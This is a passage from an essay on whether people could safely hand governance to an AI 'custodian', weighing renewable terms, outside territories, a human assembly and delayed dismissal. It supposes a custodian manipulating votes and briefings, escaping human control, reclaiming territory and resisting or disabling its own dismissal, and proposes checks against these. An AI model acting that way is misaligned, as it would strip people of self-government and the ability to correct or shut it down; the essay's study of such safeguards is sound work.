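Trials also change the people who take part. After ten years, the officials who used to run the city would have retired, and few young people would have learned their jobs. Giving up the custodian would become harder with each year of the trial, just as leaving a convent does for a woman who spends most of her twenties there before her final vows.

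Renewable terms would deal with some of this. A custodian's authority could expire every ten years unless people voted to extend it, much as temporary vows lapse if nobody renews them. Each new generation would get a vote, and if people were unsure, power would return to them by default. But the custodian could sway the vote by campaigning. A law could limit it to human message lengths and speeds, and such limits removed AI's advantage in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It would still argue as well as a coached champion debater, though, and it could talk to every voter at once. A complete ban on campaigning would be safer, but it could not undo ten years of influence over what people read.

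Regular votes might also make people less content, if having the option to leave keeps them looking for faults. That seems a small drawback, given how much a bad custodian could harm them.

### Territories outside custody

People who refused a custodian could live in territories that it did not govern. This would help those whom custody suited least, and it would restore an outside world whose inhabitants could report on their own wellbeing. The territories would need schools, money and a willingness to take newcomers, or only the well-off could use them. Researchers would have to follow those who left as well as those who stayed.

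A protective custodian would have trouble leaving these territories alone. If its job was to prevent a dangerous technology, someone living there could build the technology. The custodian would have to act at least as a gatekeeper, so people could escape most of its rules but not its final authority. Bentham's Bulldog's plan for humans to keep the solar system has the same problem, because an AI with the resources of every other star could take the solar system back at any time. Until it did, though, people would still run their own lives and governments, so they would have much more control over their lives than a zoo animal has.

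### A human voice

People could keep an assembly with the power to change the custodian's rules. Sparrow considers a version in which humans act as the legislature and AI as the executive, carrying out what the humans decide after discussion. Sparrow sees some merit in the idea but thinks it fails if the AI is intelligent enough to escape human control.

Short of that, the assembly's power would depend on what its members could find out for themselves. If the custodian wrote their briefings and predicted the effects of every proposal, members might freely vote for whatever it preferred. They would need human experts, or rival AIs that did not answer to the custodian. Otherwise their sessions could resemble the town halls at the Bryan prison camp, where the women may ask about rules that staff decide.

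### Can people dismiss a custodian?

A right of reversal would let people take back power after any handover, but a custodian by definition has the final say. If people can dismiss the AI, they have the final say, and it is closer to a very powerful civil servant. If they can't, they have no real right of reversal. Tegmark's list includes an extreme version of human control, the "enslaved god", which humans confine and use for good or ill. This would not reassure someone who wants a custodian because humans are dangerous, since humans could still misuse the AI.

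A delay would partly solve this problem. Pettit's drinker gets the key to the cupboard back at 24 hours' notice, and people could likewise have to vote twice, two years apart, to dismiss the AI. Until the second vote, the AI could still block a reckless war or a dangerous experiment. This would protect people from decisions made in a panic while leaving them the final say. It would not protect them from a majority that calmly wanted something terrible for two years, and anyone who thinks such a majority is likely will want a custodian nobody can dismiss.

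Delayed dismissal would be a fairly modest form of precommitment, and it is the closest of these arrangements to the vows of a monk who can ask Rome to release him. It also makes the hopeful argument easier to defend, because people could keep consenting instead of relying on one old vote. But the argument then no longer supports custody in the full sense.

The AI would also have to let itself be dismissed, or people would need a way to enforce the vote that it could not disable. People would also have to be able to manage without it, which they could check by running the power grid, the courts and the hospitals without the AI for a month every few years, much as hospitals test their backup generators.
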